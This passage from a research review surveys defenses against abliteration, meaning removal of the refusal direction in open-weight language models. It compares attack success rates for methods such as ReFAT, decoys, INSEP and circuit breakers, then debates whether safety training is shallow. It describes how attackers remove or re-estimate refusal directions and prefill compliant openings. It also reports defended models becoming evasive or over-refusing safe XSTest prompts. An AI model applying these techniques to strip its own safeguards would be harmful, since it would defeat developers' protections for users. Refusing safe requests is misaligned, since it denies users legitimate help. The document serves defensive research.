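$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\ z_\theta(H_x + \delta,\ y_r,\ y_c)\right]$$

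where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\delta$ for the change. Finding the worst $\delta$ takes a long search for every training example. Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal direction comes close to the worst case, so their method, ReFAT, skips the search and does that instead. It recomputes the direction from random samples during training, removes it while the model reads harmful instructions, and trains the model to refuse them anyway. With the usual signal gone, the model has to learn to refuse on other evidence.

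ReFAT sets the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless prompts, because setting it to zero degraded the model in early experiments. Marshall and colleagues predicted this kind of problem.

Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT made three models more resistant to a range of jailbreaks while preserving their general abilities. Muhamed and colleagues tested a ReFAT version of Llama 3 8B against removal of the direction. The attack succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the undefended model. However, the ReFAT version answered 60.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, down from 94.8%. An automated tool that searches over many possible edits still succeeded 85.3% of the time against ReFAT, compared with 88.7% without the defense.

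Two later methods use the same idea. DeepRefusal (Xie et al., 2025) removes the direction at random during training so that the model learns to rebuild its refusal. Its original evaluation covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and included only one attack that removes a direction. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which adds simulated abliteration to the training objective of an existing defense. They report that ART reduces the success of three attacks by 10% to 20%: abliteration, supplying the opening words of a reply, and the two combined.

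ART can also make a model evasive. Brugere and colleagues gave 500 harmful prompts to a Llama 3.2 1B model trained with ART, and it answered at least 163 of them evasively, for example by saying it wasn't sure what the user was asking. When they asked it to continue or repeated the request, none of the new replies was harmful, and 159 repeated the earlier non-answer word for word. The model was therefore not ready to comply when pressed, though it still hadn't learned to refuse properly.

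A more basic weakness of training under ablation is that an attacker can estimate a new direction from the defended model. The training teaches the model to refuse without one estimated direction, but the new refusals must still depend on something in the model. Brugere and colleagues make this objection to all three methods.

### Spreading refusal over a longer reply

The standard refusal direction comes from a single token position just before the reply. Extended refusal, proposed by Abu Shairah and colleagues in 2025, fine-tunes the model on longer refusals so that many positions carry the refusal signal. It uses the ordinary training objective of making the tokens of the desired reply more probable.

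It isn't obvious that longer refusals should help, because directional ablation acts at every token, including those in the reply. They would help only if the signal at later tokens points in a different direction, or if the extra text makes the model more likely to continue refusing for some other reason. According to Brugere and colleagues, the original evaluation used three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, one abliteration attack and no competing defenses. They didn't include the method in their own benchmark, so it is unclear how well it would withstand stronger attacks.

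### Disguising the signal

Other defenses try to make the attacker estimate the wrong direction. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, does this by editing the weights without further training. If a layer would normally write $y$ to the residual stream, the simplest version of the edited layer writes

$$y' = y - (\hat{r} \cdot y)\,\hat{r} + (\hat{r} \cdot y)\,a$$

where $\hat{r}$ is a direction associated with refusal and $a$ is a small random vector, the alias. The first two terms are the same as in weight orthogonalization. The third term writes the information that the edit removed along the alias instead. Later layers wouldn't recognize it there, so Truong also adjusts the matrices that read from the stream until their outputs on sample prompts are close to the original ones.

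The table gives a refusal score, which is higher when a model is more inclined to refuse, and accuracy on two benchmarks in percent.

| Model | Refusal score | Score after removal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 10.0 | 5.7 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, aliases | 10.2 | 7.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 7.1 | −16.0 | 74.1 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, aliases | 7.2 | −1.3 | 69.3 | 33.6 |

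On Gemma, the aliases preserved much more of the refusal score, but the model's score on mathematics problems fell by 22.6 points. The Llama result is hard to interpret. If a score of zero means that refusal and compliance are equally likely, as in Arditi and colleagues' log-odds metric, then even the undefended Llama tended to refuse after removal. That would make the Llama experiment a weak test, since other researchers have removed most refusals from the same model.

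Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal signal in place and add a louder one. They repurpose a few MLP neurons so that each reads the activation's component $a$ along the refusal direction and writes a vector along a decoy direction $u$ at right angles to it. The length of this vector is

$$s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)$$

where $s$ and $\beta$ are positive constants and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The decoy is therefore close to zero when $a$ is negative and grows with the square of $a$ when $a$ is large and positive, as it tends to be on harmful requests. It adds a large difference between harmful and harmless activations, which dominates the difference-in-means.

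For example, suppose the first entry of an activation is the refusal component and the second is the decoy. If the harmless mean is $(0, 0)$ and the harmful mean is $(7, 24)$, the attacker estimates the direction $(0.28, 0.96)$. Its cosine similarity with the true refusal direction is only 0.28. Muhamed and colleagues prove more generally that the stronger the decoy is relative to everything else that separates the two sets, the less the attacker's direction can overlap with refusal.

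A small overlap protects refusal only if the decoy also behaves differently once the attack is under way. Removing the estimated direction from $(7, 24)$ leaves $(0, 0)$, so the refusal component disappears along with the decoy. But if the attacker's edit to earlier layers has already stopped the decoy neurons from responding, the activation is $(7, 0)$. Removing the direction then leaves about $(6.5, -1.9)$, and most of the refusal component survives.

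This may be why decoys in random perpendicular directions hardly helped, reducing the success of removal only from 85.1% to 72.3% in Llama 3 8B. Muhamed and colleagues instead optimize the decoy directions with a loss that has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{confusion}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{first}}$$

The first of the four terms rewards refusing harmful requests, and the second penalizes changes to the model's predictions on harmless ones. The third, the confusion term, simulates the attack on the defended model and penalizes any effect it has on the output. The last term favors openings such as "Sorry" over "Sure", because without it the model could learn to start by agreeing and switch to refusing mid-sentence. With all four terms, the attack's success rate fell to 1.8%, compared with 43.2% without the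 confusion term.

Each optimization run takes about two minutes on one GPU, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defenses. The table gives the attack success rate in percent after removing a difference-in-means direction. Circuit breakers and representation bending are training methods that change how a model represents harmful content.

| Model | Undefended | ReFAT | Circuit breakers | Representation bending | Decoys |
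|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85.1 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 84.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7 | 8.4 | 77.6 | 24.8 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.5 | 7.4 | 65.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3 | 57.6 | 35.2 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |

Only the decoys stayed below 10% on all six models. But on the non-Llama models, the team tried three to five settings for each competing method and about 30 for its own, which gave the decoys an advantage.

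Stronger attacks succeeded more often. The automated search succeeded 18.0% of the time against the decoys on Llama 3 8B, compared with 1.3% against representation bending. The team also tested an attacker who estimates the direction again after each removal, for up to eight rounds. This attack's worst-case success rate was 58% against representation bending, 60% against ReFAT, 65% against a version of the decoys with more varied neurons, and 75% against circuit breakers. The figure for ReFAT makes it look more robust than it is, because the model's replies were already very poor after the first round. None of these defenses can therefore withstand an attacker who keeps re-estimating the direction, even one who never fine-tunes the model.

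### Making harmful and harmless activations overlap

INSEP, the method of Brugere and colleagues, tries to leave the attacker with almost no difference to measure. For each activation, let $p$ be the component along the difference-in-means direction. With $U$ for the harmful prompts and $S$ for the harmless ones, separability at a layer is

$$d = \frac{(\mathbb{E}_U[p] - \mathbb{E}_S[p])^2}{\text{Var}_U[p] + \text{Var}_S[p]}$$

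which is the squared gap between the two averages divided by the total spread within the groups. If two harmful prompts have components of 6 and 8 and two harmless ones have 1 and 3, the averages are 7 and 2 and each variance is 1, so $d = 25 / 2 = 12.5$. Halving every number leaves $d$ unchanged, because the numerator and denominator both shrink by a factor of four. The model therefore can't lower the ratio just by making its activations smaller.

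Training can lower the ratio by closing the gap or by widening the spread, and in practice it did both. In one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, it reduced the gap from 2.13 to 0.09 and increased the standard deviation from 0.39 to 1.33. Assuming both groups have the same standard deviation, $d$ fell from about 15 to about 0.002.

A model could also achieve this by losing the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so the full loss includes three terms that preserve behavior:

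$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_d\,\frac{d}{d_0} + \lambda_r \mathcal{R} + \lambda_c \mathcal{C} + \lambda_p \mathcal{P}$$

Here $d_0$ is the separability before training. $\mathcal{R}$ is low when the model gives the original model's refusals to harmful requests, and $\mathcal{C}$ is low when it gives the original answers to harmless ones. The team leaves out prompts that the original model handled wrongly, so training doesn't copy its mistakes. $\mathcal{P}$ is low when the model refuses even after its response has been prefilled with a compliant opening. Each training step uses the prompts that are currently easiest to separate and recomputes the direction, as an attacker would.

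The defended model's activations still separate harmful from harmless requests. Along the difference-in-means direction, the area under the curve fell from 0.997 to 0.488, which is about chance, but a better linear classifier still reached 0.999. An attacker could remove that classifier's direction instead. This raised harm to 0.395 on the original model, but harm was only 0.036 on the defended model. The classifier's direction already separates the requests at the first layer, so it probably reflects what the prompts are about more than the decision to refuse.

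### Seven defenses against five attacks

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defenses against five attacks, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights, using the difference-in-means direction, the affine edit, several directions at once, or the automated search. The fifth begins the model's reply with a compliant opening. The team trained each defense three times per model and repeated three of the attacks with three different samples of prompts.

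All figures in the table are averages over the models. The second column is harm averaged over the five attacks. The other two are the composite score, calculated first with this average harm and then with the harm from only the most successful attack on each model. Booster is a defense against harmful fine-tuning.

| Defense | Harm | Composite, average attack | Composite, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
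| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP had the highest average composite score on all eight models. Every other defense did worse than no defense on at least two of them. Refusal aliases had the second-lowest harm but the lowest composite score, because they made the text incoherent or evasive on several models.

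With INSEP, MMLU accuracy fell by 3.3 to 3.8 points on four models, including the three largest, and stayed level or rose slightly on the others. The share of harmless requests that Phi-4 refused rose from about 10% to 22%. Mistral 7B was the hardest model to protect, with harm between 0.23 and 0.37 depending on the attack. Under the worst attack on Mistral 7B, circuit breakers scored slightly higher than INSEP, 0.581 to 0.559, even though they produced many incoherent replies.

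The team that ran this benchmark also built the winning method and designed the composite score. It ran competing methods at their published settings where it could, but had to write its own versions of ReFAT, ART and the aliases. The reimplementation could explain why ReFAT did worse than no defense here but worked well against removal on four of the six models that Muhamed and colleagues tested. The benchmark also includes supplied openings, which INSEP trains against directly.

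Some of the team's checks address these concerns. Without the supplied openings, INSEP averaged a composite score of 0.789 and the best rival averaged 0.540. When the team trained 100 versions each of INSEP and four rivals on Qwen2.5 7B, the best result it reported for a rival was 0.763, below the 0.864 INSEP scored at its default settings.

INSEP's lead seems to come partly from training on the model's own refusals and answers and on supplied openings, not only from separability. On Qwen2.5 7B, a version trained without any use of separability scored 0.692, higher than every rival at its default settings. Using separability still helped against the attack it targets, reducing harm after removal of the difference-in-means direction from 0.430 to 0.052.

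The attacks mostly drew their prompts from the same collections as INSEP's training data. On Llama 3.2 1B, an attacker with prompts from another collection did no better, with harm of 0.033. Letting the attacker choose among five token positions helped much more, raising worst-case harm to 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training INSEP on all five positions reduced this to 0.133. The team didn't test an attacker who uses gradients to search for a new direction in the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did in ordinary models. This omission matters because such a search doesn't need the two averages to differ.

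### Defenses against fine-tuning

An older group of defenses tries to stop harmful fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tested whether two of them also withstand abliteration. TAR simulates a fine-tuning attack during training, then rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. SEAM tries to make the attack backfire. It trains the model so that the parameter changes that would improve harmful replies point against those that would improve ordinary ones:

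$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}} = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}},\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}\right)$$

Minimizing this similarity should make each gradient step toward harmful compliance damage the model's general performance. But abliteration doesn't follow a gradient, so it never triggers this damage.

The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama 3.1 8B, before and after abliteration.

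| Test set | No added defense | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM offered little protection. TAR did better, though the paper reports 33% in one table and 77% in another for what should be the same HarmBench test.

These figures overstate how often a single edited model would comply. The researchers made 96 differently edited versions of each model and counted a request as a success if any version complied. With one version chosen in advance using other prompts, the success rate against SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails, 84% on AdvBench and 8% on HarmBench. Choosing five versions raised the HarmBench rate to 90%, so the attack still takes little effort, but its success depends heavily on which versions the attacker picks.

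TAR and SEAM target fine-tuning but can fail against a simpler edit, while INSEP resists weight edits but not fine-tuning. To claim that a model resists tampering, a developer has to test it against both kinds of attack. Developers can add ART to a defense such as TAR to try to cover both.

### Blocking the content or leaving out the knowledge

Circuit breakers train the model so that harmful requests and replies produce activations unlike the original ones, which interrupts a harmful answer as the model writes it. Because this method doesn't try to strengthen refusal, a model with no working refusal could in principle still fail to produce harmful content. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, circuit breakers stopped nearly all harmful replies after removal of the refusal direction in Llama 3 and Yi, but very few in Qwen3 and Gemma 2. They also raised Yi's compliance with plain harmful requests,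 before any attack, from 27.0% to 50.3%.

Kuo and colleagues argue that any safeguard that leaves harmful knowledge in a model will remain exposed to simple attacks. Since removing refusal only gives access to abilities the model already has, another approach is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Developers couldn't tell from refusal rates whether the filtering had worked, so they would have to test the model's knowledge directly, for example with the questions in WMDP.

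Filtering works better against some harms than others. It could keep a model from learning specialized details about pathogens, but a model needs only ordinary writing skills to produce harassment or a scam email. Some dangerous knowledge is also useful for legitimate work, which the filtered model would do less well. Users could supply the missing material in a prompt or through fine-tuning, though they would first have to find it. Developers have to filter before the most expensive stage of training, so they can't add this protection to an existing model.

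## Does a removable direction show that safety training is shallow?

If erasing one direction stops a model from refusing, its safety training may seem shallow. Researchers use "shallow" for several different properties:

- Few tokens: training mainly changed how the model begins its reply.
- Few parameters: a small share of the weights produces the safe behavior.
- Few dimensions: the behavior depends on a small part of the space of activations.
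- Style: training changed how the model answers but not what it knows.
- Cheap to undo: a little data or computing is enough to reverse the training.

The refusal direction is direct evidence only about how many dimensions refusal depends on and how much it costs to remove, and a model can be shallow in one of these ways without being shallow in the others. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. If only its diagonal entries are nonzero, the matrix uses 0.02% of its entries but can still write along all 4,096 dimensions. Weight orthogonalization, by contrast, makes a rank-one change to a matrix that can alter every entry.

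### The first few tokens of the reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety training shallow if it changes a base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of the reply. In one experiment, they gave base models 330 harmful instructions and forced each reply to begin with a refusal phrase. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful.

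| Forced opening | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With no forced opening, the corresponding chat models gave harmful replies to 0% and 2.1% of the instructions. So a base model can be about as safe as a chat model once its reply starts with the right words, presumably because text that opens with an apology usually goes on to decline. Safety training could be a shortcut that makes such openings more probable and changes little else.

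But the researchers decided when to force the opening words of a refusal, whereas a chat model has to work out which requests to refuse. The experiment shows that a model can continue a refusal without safety training, which is easier than deciding when to refuse.

To see whether chat models take the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared them with their base versions on harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 had written. For an instruction $x$ and an answer $y$, they calculated the divergence between the two models' predictions at each token $k$:

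$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right)$$

Here $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before that token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer has begun, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. As the team supplied more of the answer's opening tokens, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

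The team attributes this to training that gives models little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that already refuses from the first word rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

Harmful fine-tuning also has its largest effect on the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The attack success rate against it rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

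These results fit the evidence on the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues extracted just before the first word of the reply. But the first word can depend on computation throughout the network. Comparing predictions token by token shows where in the text the decision to refuse appears, but it doesn't measure how complex that decision is.

Depth in tokens also depends on how developers train a model. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which the reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This made the model differ more from the base model at later tokens and often made it more resistant to common jailbreaks. In reasoning models, whether the model refuses can also be determined later. Yamaguchi and colleagues found, for instance, that the outcome in GPT-OSS-20B became fixed gradually over the chain of thought.

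In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the decision to refuse from the refusal phrase. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewarded the model if its decision matched the conversation's known label and the reply wasn't empty.

They tested these models on five sets of conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns. The average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen. Over-refusal on XSTest also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

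To find where training had an effect, the team compared each trained model with an untrained one given the same instructions. The two differed throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, and became more alike as the reply went on. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe.

Ma and colleagues conclude that their design, which replaces a stock phrase with an explicit judgment, removes the single point of attack that shallow training creates. This seems too strong, since a short span of text still largely determines what follows, and someone who controls the model's output could overwrite it, just as attackers now supply the opening words of a reply. The team does report that training also made the reply itself harder to subvert. The tests used scripted conversations rather than weight edits, so they don't show whether removing a direction would defeat the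 method.

### Few parameters and few dimensions

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in two Llama 2 chat models that matter for safety but not for general ability. They estimated the importance of each weight $W_{ij}$ as

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

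where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on a given reply. This approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2, for example, has an importance of 0.1. The team scored every weight once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary answers, then selected those that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero raised the attack success rate to almost 100%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.50, compared with 0.58 for the original 7-billion-parameter model. Because the questions have two or four options, guessing would score about 0.375, so a fall to 0.50 would erase about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing.

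The team also searched for directions instead of individual weights. They found the directions in each matrix's output that mattered most for refusals, then removed only the part at right angles to the directions that mattered for ordinary answers. Changing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, removed most refusals. One such edit raised the attack success rate to 71% on plain requests and 97% with an adversarial suffix, while accuracy stayed at 0.58.

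These small percentages leave out the parts of the model that refusals share with other behavior. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for refusals without sparing those that ordinary answers also need, accuracy fell to about 0.35. Removing only the most important rank lowered it to 0.38, and both scores are close to guessing. Refusals therefore rely on much more of the model than the 3% or 2.5% that a person can remove without breaking it.

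The team then tested whether freezing the safety weights would preserve safety during fine-tuning. They froze different shares of the model's weights, starting with those most important for safety, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on harmless instructions. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
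| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 28.8% | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48.1% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67.3% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing weights helped against 10 fine-tuning examples but made little difference against 50 or more, even when two-thirds of the weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. If so, the small number of safety-specific weights explains why pruning removes safety behavior but not why fine-tuning does.

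Defenders can also use a small set of safety weights. *NeuroBreak* (2025) describes a tool that improves resistance to jailbreaks by updating only the neurons it identifies as important for safety. The update takes about a minute.

### Style, knowledge and program length

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, a broader claim about everything a model learns after pretraining. It holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. As evidence, researchers point out that 1,000 examples can turn a base model into a good assistant, that fine-tuning can work while changing very few parameters, and that a well-designed prompt is sometimes enough.

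Critics have replied that some tasks keep improving with a great deal of further training. According to Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, the two sides disagree partly because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. They restate the hypothesis in terms of program length. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity of the task is

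$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

which is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model. The hypothesis then says that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one given a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it.

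The team tested mathematics, translation and instruction following with three open models. Programs as short as 151 kilobytes achieved strong performance on some of these tasks. Reaching the best scores with only a pretrained model could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes. Further training reduced that size by several orders of magnitude, so by this measure it has a large effect, even if the pretrained model already had the abilities.

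They didn't test safety, but the size of a program that suppresses refusal can be roughly estimated. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the refusal direction takes up 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, and the code to subtract it is short. So a program of perhaps 10 kilobytes can stop most refusals in a chat model of the kind Arditi and colleagues studied.

This is the complexity of undoing refusal, which may be much lower than the complexity of refusing well. A program that makes a base model refuse the right requests has to distinguish them from the rest, so it can't just add an apology to every reply. Mathematics can also count as superficial under this definition, because "superficial" here means that an ability is easy to bring out of the pretrained model, not that it is trivial or unreliable.

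Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how much of a chat model's behavior a change of style can reproduce. In base versions of Llama 2, they trained only the final matrix, which scores the possible next tokens, to imitate the chat model's predictions. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version. A harm score of 1 means the replies were harmless.

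| Measure | Base | New final matrix | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on AdvBench | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| School mathematics (%) | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |

The new matrix reproduced all of the safety gain. Averaged over the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, it reproduced 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. In one example, the model with the new matrix laid out a problem in orderly steps like the chat model's but added the numbers incorrectly.

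This is probably the best evidence that safety, more than other things models learn after pretraining, is a matter of style. It shows that a change at the last step can imitate safety training, but safety training may have made its changes earlier in the model. Arditi and colleagues found working refusal directions well before the last layers. The final matrix also has about 131 million entries, so the imitation isn't shallow in the sense of using few parameters. None of the four benchmarks includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are the hardest to sort by style alone.

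### Training that reroutes behavior

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced what training changes inside a model. They used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium, a small model that only continues text, less toxic. Its average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

Their explanation depends on how an MLP block works. It compares the activation $x$ with a set of key vectors $k_i$, and each match adds a value vector $v_i$ to the residual stream:

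$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is close to zero for negative inputs and grows with positive ones. Some value vectors in GPT-2 promote insults and swear words. DPO made tiny changes throughout the network that together shifted $x$ so that it matched their keys less well. It left the vectors and keys themselves almost unchanged.

If the dot product with a toxic key falls from 3 to 0.3, for example, the block adds much less of the toxic vector. Multiplying the key by ten brings the dot product back to 3. Lee and colleagues multiplied just seven keys by ten, and toxicity returned to 0.458. The model still predicted ordinary text as well as it had before the edit.

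Safety training can therefore change much of a model and still be shallow in the sense that it is easy to reverse. Here, the changes were spread over many layers and parameters, but they bypassed the toxic behavior without deleting it, and seven small edits reversed their effect.

Lee and colleagues think the changes were small and widespread because DPO penalizes a model for moving far from its original predictions. They contrast this with the work of Jain and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned models on synthetic tasks without such a penalty and found that the models learned "wrappers" in late layers. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) applies a similar synthetic approach to safety. It examines how activations for safe and unsafe inputs form clusters and which parameter changes cause the clustering.

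GPT-2 Medium is very small by current standards, and avoiding swear words is simpler than deciding which requests to refuse. The study shows that rerouting can happen, but not how much of the safety training in a modern chat model works this way.

### The argument from the refusal direction

The case for calling safety training superficial because of the refusal direction has three premises and a conclusion:

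- One direction controls whether the model refuses.
- Removing that direction leaves the model's abilities largely intact.
- Anything that such a small edit can remove is superficial.
- Therefore, safety training is superficial.

In many models, removing one direction removes refusals, at least those made on safety grounds. Removal works less reliably in reasoning models, and one attempt made Gemma 4 31B refuse more often. The discovery of concept cones doesn't weaken the argument that safety training is shallow, because that argument requires only one direction that works. If there are others, someone editing the model has more ways to remove refusal.

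The claim about abilities is also mostly true, although truthfulness usually falls a little and some edits do severe damage. But intact abilities are weak evidence of shallowness. Developers want safety training to change which requests a model answers without making it worse at answering them, and methods such as DPO explicitly discourage other changes. If training succeeds, removing its effect should also leave abilities intact.

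The weakest claim is that a small edit can remove only superficial things, because its truth depends on what "superficial" means. If it means "dependent on few dimensions", the claim is nearly true by definition, and the conclusion adds little to the experimental results. If it means "a matter of style" or "unreliable", the small size of the edit isn't enough to show that what it removed was superficial.

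The argument also depends on refusal being most of what safety training teaches, but removing the direction doesn't undo everything that training did. Edited models often keep the disclaimers they learned in training, and an edited Llama 2 still refuses many harmful requests when its system prompt tells it to be safe.

### Objections and replies

Refusal can depend on a complex process even if removing one direction disables it, just as cutting one wire can silence a smoke alarm with a sophisticated detector. A model may need most of its layers to work out what a request is for, and then pass the result to the rest of the network along one direction. Yeo and colleagues found that features for particular harms help activate a shared set of refusal features, which is consistent with this explanation.

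A defender of the argument can reply that safety training may have only linked refusal to an existing ability to recognize harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues found that the refusal direction already separated harmful from harmless instructions in base models, so that ability may have come from pretraining. This makes the superficial alignment hypothesis more plausible for refusal. However, those instructions were easy to tell apart, and safety training may still improve a model's judgment of borderline requests. Researchers could test this by measuring how well a base model's activations separate the borderline requests that its chat version handles correctly.

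Another objection to calling safety training shallow is that a model can still recognize harm after it stops refusing. Without the refusal direction, OLMo 3 7B made moral judgments about as accurately as before, though Llama 3.1 8B did worse. So at least some models keep an ability that a monitor might use. But this is evidence against shallowness only if safety training created that ability. If pretraining created it, the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts that it would survive.

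It is also unclear whether refusal is unusually easy to remove. Before training GPT-2 with DPO, Lee and colleagues subtracted a single toxicity vector from its last layer. Toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.245, nearly as far as with DPO, and the model's ability to predict ordinary text declined by a similar amount. GPT-2 had learned to be toxic in pretraining, so subtracting one vector can weaken a behavior even when it doesn't come from shallow later training.

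Other behaviors seem harder to remove, such as the slanted political answers that persisted after abliteration. A fair comparison would require training several behaviors into the same model with similar amounts of data, then finding the smallest edit that removes each one. If refusal needed a much smaller edit than the others, that would be evidence that safety training in particular is shallow.

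Finally, a model can be reliable in ordinary use even if someone with its weights can easily change it. Llama 2 7B Chat gave no harmful replies to Qi and colleagues' 330 instructions when they asked normally. Someone with the weights can alter any part of a model. Wei and colleagues point out that anyone who wants a Llama 2 without safeguards can already download the base version.

But the two kinds of weakness are connected. Adversarial suffixes can suppress the refusal direction using text alone. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the original Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies in about 40% of the multi-turn conversations. A company that fine-tunes a model on 50 harmless examples, as Wei and colleagues did, might also remove most of its refusals by accident. Such failures are better evidence of unreliable safety training than the success of a deliberate weight edit.

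The experiments also cover few models. In *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Ulurmak and Kurban review 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and warn against generalizing from this research. They accept that refusal can depend on a separable mechanism in the models tested, but they don't think this establishes that training after pretraining changes only style, or that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter". Their caution is reasonable, given how much of the evidence comes from Llama 2, but this gap in the evidence doesn't show that safety training is deep.

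### What a deeper result would look like

Each meaning of "shallow" suggests a different test. If safety training reached beyond the first few tokens, the model would go back to refusing after a harmful opening to its reply, and its predictions would still differ from the base model's well into the reply. If safety didn't depend on a small, separate set of weights, pruning enough weights to remove refusals would also make the model much less capable. Wei and colleagues suggest that future training should aim to make safety weights hard to isolate.

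To count as deep in the number of dimensions it uses, refusal would have to survive an attacker who estimates a new direction after every removal. None of the defenses that Muhamed and colleagues tested this way preserved refusal. If safety were more than style, retraining only the final matrix might reproduce refusals of obviously harmful requests but would fail on borderline ones.

A model could pass these tests without having better judgment about which requests to refuse. A developer could entangle refusal with general ability so thoroughly that removing refusal also destroys the model's general ability, and the model might still refuse the wrong requests.

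Anyone with enough data and computing power can retrain a model, so the cost of undoing safety training has to be compared with something. When the developer also publishes the base model, the natural comparison is the cost of turning that base model into an equally capable assistant that doesn't refuse. An attacker could do that instead, so making safety training more expensive than that to undo would add no protection. For most large models, an edit that costs a few dollars is far cheaper than that.
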